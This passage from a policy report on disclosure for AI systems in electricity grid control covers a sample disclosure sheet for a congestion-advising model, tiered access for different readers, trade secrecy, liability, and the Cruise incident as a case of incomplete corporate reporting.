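| Sheh and Stanley's concept note | No, it plans voluntary guidance | Requirements that operators pass to suppliers |
| Operational-technology principles | No | AI components and their risks, from vendor to operator |

### A one-page disclosure for the congestion adviser

None of these documents provides a page that a control-room manager could read in five minutes. The adviser's supplier might write one like this, using results from its tests and trials.

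| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Recommends switching actions to relieve overloaded lines. The operator decides. Not for automatic switching or restoring power after a blackout. |
| ODD | Load of 8 to 20 GW; wind and solar up to 60 per cent of supply; at most one line out for any reason; measurements under 60 seconds old; no severe-storm warning. |
| Performance | 99.2 per cent of 3,650 recommendations relieved the overload and met the N-1 rule (95 per cent interval 98.8 to 99.4). With a major line out, 60 per cent of 50 did (46 to 72). |
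| Known failures | Wrong breaker positions caused 10 of last year's 30 errors. In simulator trials, operators accepted 9 of 10 bad recommendations. |
| Explanation | Predicted line loads after the action and after the worst single failure. These come from the checking program and do not show how the model chose the action. |
| Safeguards | The checking program blocked 19 of the 30 errors. A new comparison with measured flows caught 320 of 400 simulated errors in breaker position. A monitor withholds advice outside the ODD; it caught 95 of 100 simulated exits. |
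| Version | Model 3.1, with last year's network, software and data feeds. |
| Withdraw if | The model, a data feed or the network changes significantly before new tests; seven errors occur in a month; or mismatches in breaker position double. |

The ODD allows one line to be out, but when that line is a major one, the advice is wrong 40 per cent of the time. A buyer who sees both facts on one page could ask the supplier to exclude major-line outages from the ODD until it improves the model. The buyer would get 50 fewer recommendations a year, and the other 3,600 would contain only ten errors, a success rate of 99.7 per cent. If the two facts were 80 pages apart in a manual, the buyer might miss the conflict.

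The sheet also includes a line on what the explanation does not show. An operator who knows that the load figures come from the checking program can use them as a separate check on the advising model. Without that line, the operator might mistake the figures for an explanation of the model's reasoning.

A page this short has to leave out details such as how the engineers judged each recommendation, so it should link every figure to the test report. It should also be dated and name the person at the supplier who approved it, so that a deployer knows whom to ask when the figures no longer match how the system performs in use.

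### What each reader would see

The five main readers need different parts of this information. Tiered access means giving each group what it needs and restricting the rest.

| Reader | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether the grid is inside the ODD now, predicted loads, and any known weakness that applies today | Test methods and attribution charts, which take too long to read |
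| Deployer's engineers | The full sheet, test report, results on their own network and notice of updates | Source code and other customers' data |
| Regulator | The same material, raw test cases, the right to run new tests, and code if doubts remain | Nothing relevant to safety |
| Investigator | The inputs, outputs, blocked actions, screen contents and software version during the event | Records unrelated to the event |
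| Public | Purpose, who decides, yearly error rate, serious incidents, withdrawals and the assessor's name | Line names, exact limits and unrepaired weaknesses |

Operators receive less information because they have little time to read it, not because they can't be trusted with it. They should be able to open the full sheet during a quiet shift. When a major line is out, the screen should show the 60 per cent figure instead of the yearly average.

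Investigators depend on records that someone decided to keep before anything went wrong. Under the AI Act, deployers must normally keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a fault that develops slowly. If each of the adviser's recommendations needs 50 megabytes of records, a year of records takes up about 183 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary laptop, so the company could easily keep ten years of records.

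Neighbouring grid operators might need their own disclosure tier. They need to know about unusual switching near a shared border, but they don't need the adviser's test report. A short notice before each such action could reduce the confusion that RAND found in its simulations.

The public version could fit in a paragraph. It might say that software recommends switching actions, that a human operator makes each decision, and that about one in 120 recommendations last year was wrong, including those the safeguards stopped. The error rate might alarm some readers, so it would be fairer to show it with the number of errors the safeguards stopped and the operators' own record without the software.

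### Security and trade secrets

The security objection is strong for details that an attacker could use. The adviser stops when its measurements are more than 60 seconds old, so an attacker who knew this limit could shut the adviser down on a difficult day by delaying the data. A list of the breaker-position errors that the checking program misses would be even more useful to an attacker.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for overall performance, because knowing that the adviser is right 99.2 per cent of the time does not help anyone cause an error. Secrecy also puts defenders at risk, because another grid company with the same adviser may have the same weakness without knowing it. The supplier should tell every deployer about a serious fault immediately, even if it tells the public only after a repair. Security researchers do something similar when they give a software company time, often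 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it.

American energy regulation offers a precedent for tiered disclosure. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission restricts detailed information about critical energy infrastructure, but people with a legitimate need can apply for it and sign a non-disclosure agreement. A university group that wanted to test the adviser's explanations could apply for access under a similar arrangement.

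Trade secrecy justifies withholding less than suppliers may claim. It is a reason to withhold the adviser's code, training data and ten million model parameters, because a rival could learn a good deal from them. That reason doesn't extend to the adviser's error rate, ODD or list of failure modes, since a rival could not rebuild the adviser from those. Suppliers may also worry that rivals will quote their errors in sales material, which is a reason to make every supplier report in the same format.

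Tiered disclosure can fail if the supplier alone decides what belongs in each tier, and Tesla's redaction requests to NHTSA suggest how much a company may try to withhold. A better rule would require the supplier to give a reason for each item it withholds, let the regulator reject weak reasons, and set a date for reviewing the items that remain withheld. Members of the public would still have to trust the regulator's judgement about material they cannot see.

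### Cost and liability

Most of the cost of disclosure comes from producing the evidence, which a buyer needs anyway. Once the test report exists, the one-page sheet might take an engineer a few days. A standard sheet could save work, because a supplier with 20 customers would not have to answer 20 different questionnaires, though each grid company would still need results for its own network. A small supplier may struggle to pay for tests that a large one can afford, and shared simulators or public test facilities would help more than weaker disclosure rules.

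Suppliers also fear that their statements will be used against them in court. Their lawyers may respond by listing every danger they can think of, which protects the supplier but makes the few warnings that matter hard to find. Requiring numbers on the sheet partly avoids this problem. A deployer learns more about what to expect from "60 per cent of 50 recommendations" than from "Performance may vary during outages", which could appear in any manual.

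Refusing to disclose information also carries legal risks. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive lets individuals claim for harms such as injury and damage to private property, but it doesn't cover a factory's lost production in a blackout. The contract between the supplier and the grid company therefore has to deal with much of the potential loss.

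### When the model's supplier withholds details

The adviser's supplier might use a general-purpose language model from another company to turn the checking program's results into sentences. The model's developer may refuse to describe its training data in detail or to say exactly when it changes the model.

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build systems on them, such as the adviser's supplier, enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. This includes the model's architecture, its number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data, but the developer can still protect trade secrets. None of these facts would show how often the model misstates a line load. Because the developer owes this information to the supplier, a grid company that buys the finished adviser may receive nothing directly.

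If a grid company turned a general-purpose assistant into a safety component itself, instead of going through a supplier, it could become the provider under the Act, with all of a provider's duties. The assistant's original developer would normally have to cooperate, unless the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

Even with little information from the developer, a deployer can truthfully state:

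- which model and version it uses, or that the developer does not guarantee a fixed version
- how the whole system performed in the deployer's own tests, with dates and conditions
- what the model can and cannot affect
- which safeguards check its output
- what the developer has declined to disclose

A grid operator cannot claim to know why the model produces an answer or which data shaped it. It also cannot be sure that the training data excluded public test questions. Testing the model on private records from the operator's own grid mostly avoids this problem, because the model is very unlikely to have seen them.

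Unannounced changes are a bigger risk, because they make the deployer's test results out of date. The deployer can rerun a fixed set of questions every night and compare the answers. If a change affects 1 per cent of answers, the chance that 500 independent questions include at least one affected answer is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3 per cent.

The nightly test works best when the model gives the same answer each time. Many language models vary their wording, so the test should compare the load figures and the recommended action, not the exact text. It cannot detect a change that affects only situations missing from the 500 questions.

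The deployer could use the contract to ask for a fixed version of the model, 90 days' notice of its withdrawal, and prompt warning of serious faults. If the developer refuses, the deployer should use the model only for tasks where software can check everything that matters, such as putting known load figures into words. A switching recommendation from the same model would be much harder to check if its reasons were hidden and the model could change overnight.

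### Cruise's incomplete account

Disclosure rules depend on companies reporting honestly. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

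Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. In meetings with officials that day, they played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that internet problems probably stopped some officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another agency, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

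Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and said the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine, after agreeing to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission.

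Cruise was already required to report, and it filed its reports. Officials discovered the omission because an agency had obtained the full recording. A written summary would have contained only what Cruise chose to write, no matter how detailed the template.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. The suspension hurt the company far more, because it stopped the driverless service. If a company gains G by hiding a fact, has a probability q of being caught and then pays a penalty F, concealment has a negative expected payoff only when

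qF > G.

Suppose hiding a fault in the adviser would save its supplier £5 million. If the chance of detection were 20 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed £25 million to make hiding the fault unprofitable. If better checks raised that chance to 80 per cent, the penalty would only have to exceed £6.25 million. Verification and penalties therefore work best together, and a regulator that can't impose huge fines has good reason to invest in checking.

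Under the AI Act, a company that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

Harsh penalties may frighten staff into reporting less, and early reports are bound to contain gaps. Under the Act, a company that learns of an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure must report it within two days, but it can file an incomplete report first and complete it later. EU aviation law protects people who report safety incidents from punishment, except in cases of wilful misconduct or gross negligence. A grid regulator could similarly exempt honest mistakes in early reports from penalties, while severely penalising companies that leave out facts they already knew.

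Checking the adviser's disclosures would take few resources. The system could send a copy of every recommendation to a store that neither the supplier nor the grid company can alter. If the supplier hid ten of the year's 30 errors, an auditor who rechecked a random tenth of the 3,650 recommendations would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the hidden errors. Rechecking all the recommendations at 20 seconds each would take about 20 hours on one computer. The auditor would also need measured line flows from a separate source to catch errors caused by wrong breaker positions.
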